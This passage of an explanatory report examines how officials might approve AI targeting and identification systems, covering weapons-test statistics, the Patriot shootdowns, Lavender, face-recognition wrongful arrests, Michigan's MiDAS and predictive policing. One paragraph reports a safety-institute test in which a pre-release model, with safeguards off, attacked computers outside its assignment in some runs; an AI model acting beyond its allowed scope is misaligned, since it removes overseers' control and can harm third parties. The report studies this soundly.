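In each trial, the weapon flies over a test range without ammunition, and a device records whom it would have attacked. Actors play the fighters and civilians, so the testers know whether each choice was correct, which an army seldom knows after a real attack. But the actors follow a script, and real fighters may behave differently.

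The mix of people on the range matters as much as the number of trials. Take a weapon that detects 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians. On a range with equal numbers of each, about 1 percent of its attacks would be on civilians. In the earlier example, where 10 of the 10,000 people in view were combatants, the figure was about 91 percent. To keep wrongful attacks below 1 in 1,000 there, the weapon could misidentify only about one civilian in a million:

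0.001 × 9.5 attacks on fighters ÷ 9,990 civilians ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Testers would have to show it more than 3 million civilians without an error.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 100 a day for 30 days, and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because the light, actors and terrain are the same. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which support a claim of fewer than 1 wrongful attack in about 92.

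An enemy can make even a perfect test sample unrepresentative by changing the conditions on the battlefield. Suppose an unusual pattern of heat and smoke makes the weapon attack the wrong person half the time, but arises by chance in only 1 trial in 20,000. The weapon's error rate on the range is then 1 in 40,000, and it has a 93 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the enemy discovers the pattern and creates it in one battlefield engagement in five, a tenth of the weapon's attacks will be on the wrong person.

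Some enemies would want the weapon to kill the wrong people. In a June letter to the defence secretary about the risks of revising the directive in a hurry, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that an adversary could trigger friendly fire or civilian harm so that an ally restricts American use of its bases. Tests that only check whether an enemy can hide from the weapon would miss this danger.

An approver should therefore ask for both the error rate in ordinary conditions and the worst error rate that a hostile testing team could produce. The second rate can't guarantee how the weapon will perform against every future enemy, but it gives some idea of how much effort it would take to trick the weapon.

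### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air defence system, can track, classify and engage an incoming missile automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. In April another hit an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

A British military inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In the Hornet's case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that the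 system was in automatic mode, and the system fired.

In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one shootdown per 20,500 flights, yet 18 percent of the Patriots' targets were friendly. The share was high despite the low rate per flight because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

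A test with 3,000 friendly flights would probably not have exposed the problem. At one shootdown in 20,500 flights, the Patriot would have had an 86 percent chance of passing. Testers who concentrated on missiles would have learned even less about how it treated friendly aircraft.

The Patriot case shows that a weapon built to intercept missiles can kill people, and that the number of missiles it stops isn't enough to judge it by. The case doesn't show that machines always identify targets worse than people do, since a crew made the final decision to fire at the Tornado.

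### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it had rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked about 37,000 people. Staff who checked a sample of several hundred found the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

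The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and commanders assessed proportionality for each strike. Abraham's figures come from anonymous officers, and nobody outside the army has been able to check the sample.

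If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. They made up 10 percent of the people marked, but only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second figure, which sounds far better. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

Even the 10 percent depends on what the army counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have missed some errors.

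Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because people ordered the strikes. A similar American system probably wouldn't need senior review, since Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons. An approver who asks only whether a product is a weapon could let through software that supplies the targets for thousands of attacks.

### The school in Minab

In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. American forces used AI tools from Anthropic in their Iran operations, according to the same report.

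Those facts have led people to suspect that AI selected the school. But the use of AI in a campaign doesn't show that it chose a particular target or, if it did, that it caused the mistake. An analyst using an old map could also have mistaken the school for part of the base. Establishing AI's role would require the record of how the building got on the target list, including who or what proposed it, how old the information was and what checks followed.

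The answer also affects the remedy. If software proposed the school and nobody checked closely, the military should restrict that software. If people relied on outdated records, more automation might have helped. Bloomberg describes targeting experts who hope software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Until investigators publish evidence of how the school became a target, Minab is a reason to demand records of every targeting decision, but we can't use it to judge how often AI makes mistakes.

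### Which crash types carry over to weapons

Cummings uses the record of self-driving cars to predict how weapons will fail, because armies publish so little about their failures. She expects weapons to have similar trouble with false detections, uncertainty and planning, and to have faults that appear only in real use. The table applies her four types of crash to weapons, with invented examples.

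| Failure in a car | A similar failure in a weapon |
|---|---|
| It brakes for something that isn't there | It takes a shadow for a vehicle and fires |
| Someone does something it did not predict | A fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands, and it fires anyway |
| It misses a pole or a flooded road | It misses the family sheltering beside its target |
| It sees a cyclist but chooses a bad path | It identifies a target correctly but attacks from an angle that endangers a house |

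The percentages for cars don't apply to weapons, because they depend on city traffic and on what a car does after a mistake. False detections may account for half of the car crashes Cummings counted, but a car that detects an obstacle that isn't there usually only brakes. A weapon that makes the same kind of mistake may fire, so false detections could be the deadliest errors in a weapon even though they are usually the mildest in a car.

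Cummings also points out that weapons can move too fast for people to supervise, while self-driving cars have remote staff. She concludes that people should certify these weapons through much better testing before use. She wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges, because developers discovered the most troublesome car failures only on real streets. She writes that the United States has meanwhile cut its AI testing workforce considerably.

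She prefers this to a general ban because the AI in a weapon can be the same as that in a smart home device or an airliner's route planner. She also cites the countries that have stayed out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines as an example of the limits of bans. The overlap with civilian products is a good argument against banning the technology but a weaker one against banning a use of it, since the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chlorine as a weapon while factories continue to make it. States could also use physical ranges and still ban some uses. Tests on a range can show how often a weapon hits civilians, but states would still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit.

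Cummings objects most firmly to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which she considers highly unsuitable for weapons. Much of her evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. She cites studies in which GPT-4 struggled to plan paths on a grid and the best score on spatial reasoning tasks was 53 percent. She also argues that such models cannot do mathematics reliably or check their own work.

Some of this evidence is out of date because newer models do better. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent under its standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive grid puzzles. The best score in March was about 0.5 percent. People can solve all of these puzzles, so spatial reasoning remains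 a weakness, but a much smaller one than GPT-4's results suggest.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily stay within its limits. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web in September 2026, Astra carried out a simulated attack on computers outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A weapon must stay within an approved area and set of targets, so this result supports Cummings's caution better than the old mathematics scores do. None of these tests measured how well a model distinguishes fighters from civilians.

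### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, but in February 2026 it refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the technology wasn't yet reliable enough, and the company insisted humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon replied that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and blacklisted the company. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

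Anthropic argues that a developer knows its product's weaknesses and shouldn't sell it for a task it expects the product to fail. The Pentagon can answer that elected governments decide how to defend a country, and that soldiers can't depend on a tool whose supplier might withdraw it during a war. Both arguments have force, but they concern different questions. An engagement test could show whether a model is reliable enough, but it couldn't settle whether the developer or the government has the right to judge the result.

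The refusal on grounds of reliability could also be temporary. If a future model passed demanding tests, Anthropic would have to drop this objection or rely on its other claim, that a human should make the final decision. Asaro's and Sparrow's moral objections would still apply.

The administration has since made its position policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, so on paper both sides want reliable systems. They disagree about who may refuse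 to supply them.

### What Washington has changed

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg, which saw the document, reports that it describes a future move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

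A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future, so both can be true. An approver should still ask what counts as a critical decision. If a person decides to start a mission and software then picks each target, officials could claim a human was in the loop even if nobody had looked at the people under attack.

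The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon was still revising the directive at the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of a Washington Post report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to what an applicant must show.

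The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and verification of AI systems but gives no maximum error rate for weapons. It gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for internal review, and they need to publish those methods only where appropriate. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. That instruction comes in a passage about computing facilities, so the range may be a place for testing software rather than the physical site Cummings recommends.

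Gallego asked what the new directive would do to prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths, including deaths caused by software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

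The Pentagon is setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the command's organisers wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands. Performance in the field is better evidence than a vendor's claims. But if the military chooses the highest scorer among dozens of drones, the winner's score will tend to be too high, because the scores are noisy and choosing the highest favours drones that got lucky. The military should test the winner again before trusting its score. Combat is also a poor place to discover wrongful attacks, because civilians suffer the errors and the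 army may never learn who they were.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva. In early September 2026, hundreds of diplomats negotiated a draft text there. On the last day, according to Adevărul, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours. Each brought around ten lawyers, almost double the number in many other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments.

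The United States and Russia secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify a military target identified by AI before an attack. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that they also removed the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and a provision on ethics. Both articles rely on the Washington Post's account, and the American and Russian foreign ministries did not comment to the newspaper.

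One reasonable objection to requiring a person to verify every target is that a ship under attack from twenty missiles can't wait while an officer examines each one. Diplomats could meet that objection by limiting the requirement to attacks on people. The removal of the reliability requirement is harder to defend, because the White House's own memorandum requires American systems to be reliable.

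In November the treaty's review conference gave negotiators two more years to work on an instrument, which may not be legally binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. An approver who has to decide before 2028 will have to rely on existing law and national rules.

### Intercepting missiles and attacking people

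A gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that finds and attacks people can both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they differ in almost everything an approver needs to know.

| Question | Intercepting a missile | Attacking a person |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the target? | Mostly speed, direction and radar signal | Conduct, membership and intentions |
| Can testers know the right answer? | Usually | On a range, but often not in combat |
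| What if the weapon waits? | The missile may hit within seconds | There is often time to learn more |
| What does a false alarm do? | Often wastes ammunition, but can destroy an aircraft | Can kill a civilian |
| Can the target surrender? | No | Yes |

Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this difference. It exempts weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment and an operator can stop them. But an aircraft with a pilot is also equipment, so a Patriot battery could qualify even though Patriots killed three aircrew in 2003. A safer exemption would cover only targets that cannot carry a person, such as rockets and small drones, and require tests with large numbers of friendly and civilian aircraft.

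Faster approval makes most sense for those targets. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone weapons directing officials to treat delay as an operational risk. They can reuse test data from comparable cases, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. Anyone who refuses a request must give written reasons. Reusing data saves time when the weapon, its settings and its use are the same, but it would be a mistake to apply results from an empty desert to an airfield where light aircraft land. Requiring reasons only for refusals may also make officials too quick to approve.

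Targets such as warships and tanks fall between missiles and individual people. They have people inside, but their shape, size and signals are easier to measure than a person's legal status. A military could reasonably seek approval to let the weapon attack warships in an area of open sea without civilian traffic, for a few hours at a time, if testers had tried to fool it with merchant ships and decoys. Something like Arkin's ethical governor could enforce the limits on area and time. Someone would still have to watch for a crew that surrendered.

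The evidence available in 2026 doesn't support approving a weapon that hunts individuals among civilians. Approving one for the town in the earlier example would require error-free trials with more than 3 million civilians, and an enemy could make those trials obsolete with a new disguise. A developer who wants better evidence could start by testing the weapon on a physical range, where a hostile team tries to make it attack the wrong people and outside observers count the mistakes.

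## Decide on a system that picks out suspects

A wrong name on a list of suspects harms nobody until somebody acts on it. A detective can check the name before making an arrest and so correct the mistake, which a commander cannot do after firing a weapon. Whoever approves such a system therefore has to judge the software together with what investigators do with its output. Such processes have failed in the United States. Police have arrested innocent people after searching photograph databases for a face from a crime scene, and Michigan used a computer to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

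### What the face tests measure

NIST regularly tests face recognition software from companies around the world. In the August 2026 results, IDEMIA Public Security came first in most scenarios. The company says its software made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching travellers at a border with visa pictures, but its announcement gives no absolute error rates. For a 2023 round, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that IDEMIA's software found the right person 99.88 percent of the time in a database of 12 million mugshots, or about one miss in 830 searches.

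Face recognition is likely to be less accurate on a detective's blurred street image than on a good mugshot. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to excellent mugshots, taken by an attendant with the subject's cooperation. Crumpler's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (2020) cites NIST figures showing that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 percent on good mugshots to 9.3 percent on pictures taken "in the wild". In a 2017 NIST test on video from a sports venue, leading algorithms identified between 36 and 87 percent of people, depending on where the camera was. Newer software handles poor images better, but picture quality still matters.

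The 99.88 percent also covers only people who were in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) says this kind of measure suits police investigations in which a person reviews the most similar faces. Such searches use no minimum score, so the software returns only innocent people whenever the culprit is not in the database. NIST also warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.95 does not mean the match is 95 percent likely to be right.

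### Differences between groups

False positive rates vary much more between groups of people than the headline figures show. NIST used good visa-style pictures to search a database of about 350,000 people photographed at borders. It compared men and women born in four regions, using region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. False positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women in one example, and about 19 times as common for West African women in another. But with one algorithm NIST cites, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

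Part of the gap arises because a group with more photographs in the database has more chances of a false match. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches occur almost entirely within a group, this difference explains a factor of 3.4 and leaves a factor of about 60. There were only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment widens their gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold.

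Better cameras won't remove these differences. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives occur even in pristine pictures, mainly because faces resemble each other. A police force can choose an algorithm with smaller differences, but it still needs to test that algorithm on its own database. It should also check that it is buying the version NIST tested, since companies submit prototypes to NIST that may differ from the products they sell.

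### Where the wrongful arrests went wrong

In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police later searched for the thief's face using a still from the shop's camera, and an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth on the list of candidates, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him. An analyst chose Williams from the list. Detectives then showed a line-up of six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the recording but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours, although nobody had checked where he was during the theft.

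The line-up added little evidence to the software's match, because the software picks people who look like the culprit, and a witness shown one lookalike and five other people is likely to choose the lookalike. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 6 percent of the time. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, being picked raises the chance that he is guilty to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.06) = 91 percent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 60 percent.

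The same failure recurs in later cases, though some arrests had no line-up at all.

| Person arrested | What followed the match | What police could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | A contractor who had only seen the recording picked him | His whereabouts during the theft |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | A carjacking victim picked her from an eight-year-old photograph | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman on the recording was not visibly so |
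| Trevis Williams, New York | The victim picked him from a line-up | He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | Police in Fargo, North Dakota, named her as a bank fraud suspect | Her bank records |

In the New York case, the victim had described an Amazon delivery driver. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* notes that police did not ask Amazon about him. The department denies that face recognition has led it to make false arrests. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, according to *Facial Recognition Error Jails Innocent Woman* (2026), a digest of press reports. Prosecutors dropped the case after investigators looked at records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

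Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, also spent six months in jail, over bank frauds in Maryland. OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) says the authorities relied on the facial recognition match without properly verifying it. She lost her job, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that she is still recovering five years later.

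The latest count comes from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, which describes Robert Dillon as the fifteenth person arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026 and blames people as much as machines. Most of those arrested were Black, although Dillon is white.

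Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police have run. The true number of wrongful arrests may also be higher. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that some defendants never learned that face recognition had contributed to their arrest.

### How well people check a match

A trained person can catch many false matches. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues asked 184 people to rate how sure they were that the two photographs in each of 20 difficult pairs showed the same person. The score is the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

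| Who compared the faces | Score (median for each group of people) |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, who have less training | 0.87 |
| "Super-recognisers", people with unusual natural ability | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |

Phillips and colleagues got the best results when they averaged one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The median score was then 1.0, higher than for two examiners together. The examiners had up to three months and could use their professional tools, whereas a detective glancing at a screen is probably closer to the students.

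The researchers chose the experiment's pairs, and the examiner and the algorithm judged them independently. In a police search, the algorithm chooses the pair. The examiner sees an innocent person only if the software has already rated him similar to the culprit, so the examiner gets the hardest cases and the algorithm's score adds little new evidence. Results from twenty pairs are also weak evidence about searches of millions. A police force should have trained examiners review matches, but it should test those examiners on the candidates its own software returns.

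### Live cameras in Essex

British police also use live face recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers at once. Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that thirteen forces were using it by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the home secretary said the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50.

Two recent tests of the system in Essex differ on how many people it misses. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 volunteers to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. The system identified about half of those on the watchlist and very rarely identified anyone wrongly. The National Physical Laboratory used existing test data and found that the software identified 89 percent of those it should have, with a false positive rate of 0.017 percent, according to Biometric Update's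 *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. The two tests may have used different versions of the algorithm, since the police have updated it. The Cambridge test is more relevant for predicting what happens on a street.

Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says Essex Police scanned 2.5 million faces. Even at a rate of 0.017 percent, that would mean about 425 false alerts. The group also says the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime.

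Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge test found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than others on it, and that the force paused its use of them. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) says the laboratory found a similar difference but did not consider it statistically significant. These were correct identifications of people on the list. But if two men are wanted for the same conduct and the cameras are more likely to identify the Black man, he is more likely to be arrested.

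According to Big Brother Watch, Essex Police had also planned to use a threshold that the laboratory had found fair for another company's software. The same threshold can give different results in different products, so that test could not show it would be fair in the software Essex was using. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased.

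### How Michigan accused the unemployed

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. Michigan introduced it in 2013, after a recession during which its unemployment agency ran up a $3.8 billion debt to the federal government, according to University of Michigan (2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how the system worked.

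1. The system compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported, and looked back over six years of old claims.
2. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that he no longer checked. One question asked whether he had intentionally given false information.
3. If he did not answer within ten days, or gave certain answers, the system recorded fraud.
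4. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Some discrepancies arose because the system could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a roofer earns a total of $6,500 in January and February, loses his job and truthfully claims benefits in March. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, his pay becomes $500 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout March. Fraud also requires intent, which neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered questionnaire shows.

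The state could take money from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan reported that Jason Doss lost more than $14,000 from his pay and, according to the agency, still owed nearly $70,000, including a penalty of more than $62,000. He and other workers said the state never told them exactly what they had done wrong.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found a 93 percent error rate. A document published by the Maryland General Assembly cites a review of 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone. The finding of fraud was wrong in 85 percent of them, or about 34,000. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the same review, the error rate was 44 percent in cases where a person had some part in the decision.

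The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal may be more likely to be innocent, so that figure alone would be weak evidence of the system's overall accuracy. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, and many could not appeal in time. An approver who took the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy would have been seriously mistaken.

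A programmer could have verified that MiDAS recorded fraud exactly when its rules required, but the rules were wrong. The state could have discovered this by checking a few hundred accusations before collecting any money. If the true error rate was 85 percent, even a sample of 20 would have contained about 17 false accusations.

### How long correction took

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state in 2015. In 2017 the state settled a separate federal lawsuit and agreed to reforms. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

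Compensation took much longer. The appeals court in *Cahoo* let claims go ahead because the state must give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that Bauserman's group could seek money from the state for violations of its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

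Only about 8,100 of some 40,000 accused people were eligible for the settlement, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It covers people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, because state law gave them six months to act and the lawsuit began that September. Divided equally, $20 million comes to about $2,500 each before legal fees. Repaying a fine does not give back a home that someone lost while waiting, so correcting mistakes afterwards is a poor substitute for checking beforehand.

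### When searches create their own evidence

Police can find only the offences they look for, so an early mistake can grow if software uses past records to decide where they look next.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends a patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds an offence every other day. After a year, the first district has about 193 recorded offences and the second still has 10. In the records, the first district now has 19 times as much crime as the second, and each day's data appear to confirm the software's choice.

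Sending patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but doesn't correct the error. On average, the first district keeps receiving 11 patrols for every 10 in the second, so police keep recording 11 offences there for every 10 in the second. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One remedy they propose is to give less weight to offences found where the software was more likely to send police. In the example, counting offences per patrol would show that both districts have the same rate, provided police visit both. The software therefore has to send some patrols to places it would not otherwise choose, which takes officers' time. Without those patrols, data from these places would be missing, as some outcomes are from the bail records.

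Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a commercial prediction algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. In their simulation, the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The effect depends on the data, since burglary victims, for example, report the crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and those guided by human analysts. The trial did not show whether either set of patrols was fair.

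Face databases can produce a similar loop. An arrest often adds a mugshot to the database, and the person arrested becomes a candidate in every later search. If police arrest one group more often, its members make up more of the database and are falsely matched more often. A force can interrupt the loop by deleting the photographs of people it arrested wrongly.

### What detectives could lose without it

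Refusing to use face recognition also harms people, because a picture is the only evidence in some crimes. New York's police department says that in 2019 it made 9,850 requests for face comparisons and obtained 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. The figures don't show how many of those matches were correct or how many cases detectives could have solved another way. If only a tenth of the murder and rape matches led to the right person, and detectives had no other lead in those cases, about 13 murder and rape cases that year would have depended on face recognition.

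A search can also help the innocent. In Florida, prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with killing a friend in a car crash, although he said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used face recognition to find a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

The alternative is often an eyewitness, and eyewitnesses make many mistakes. Wells and colleagues (2020) combined field studies of 6,734 police line-ups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41 percent of them and someone the police knew was innocent in about 24 percent, so more than a third of all picks were certainly wrong. The Innocence Project says mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 69 percent of the 375 American convictions that DNA evidence had overturned by 2020.

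This is a good argument for using a face search to find someone for detectives to investigate by other means. It doesn't support treating the search and a line-up as two separate pieces of evidence. In the Detroit and New York cases, police combined the software's mistake with a witness's.

### Policies that call a match a lead

Many American police forces already forbid relying on a face recognition match alone. The Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security recommend using face recognition only as an investigative lead and never as the sole basis for an arrest. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* requires officers to establish any connection to a crime through further investigation.

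Such a rule is too weak if almost anything counts as further investigation. The report that named Robert Williams carried a notice in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, and the detectives could say that the line-up was their additional evidence. His 2024 settlement with Detroit prohibited arrests based only on a match followed directly by a line-up. According to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), searches in Detroit have since fallen by 91 percent from their 2023 level. It would be useful to know whether the police now solve fewer crimes.

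### American rules on machine evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sees a gap when someone offers a machine's output without an expert. One of its examples is a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system without knowing how it works.

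The committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap by applying the same test to the machine's output. Its revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. Tests on mugshots of cooperative people would be weak evidence that a system works on a dim image from a shop camera.

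Supporters of the rule, including the ACLU, say courts already receive such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that trial lawyers fear the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data, others worry about the cost of experts, and the Justice Department thinks Rule 702 is enough.

The rule is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release its revised draft for public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In October, experts who spoke to the committee struggled to distinguish AI output from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported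 on 3 November that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

Even if the courts adopted it, Rule 707 would do little to protect someone like Robert Williams. The federal evidence rules mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and prosecutors dropped his case before trial. Someone fined by a state agency would not benefit either, because the rule covers trials. Protection has to come earlier, from the police force or agency that buys the software.

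### European duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act comes closer to this because it regulates the system before anyone uses it. Since February 2025 it has banned using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or a suspect in certain serious crimes.

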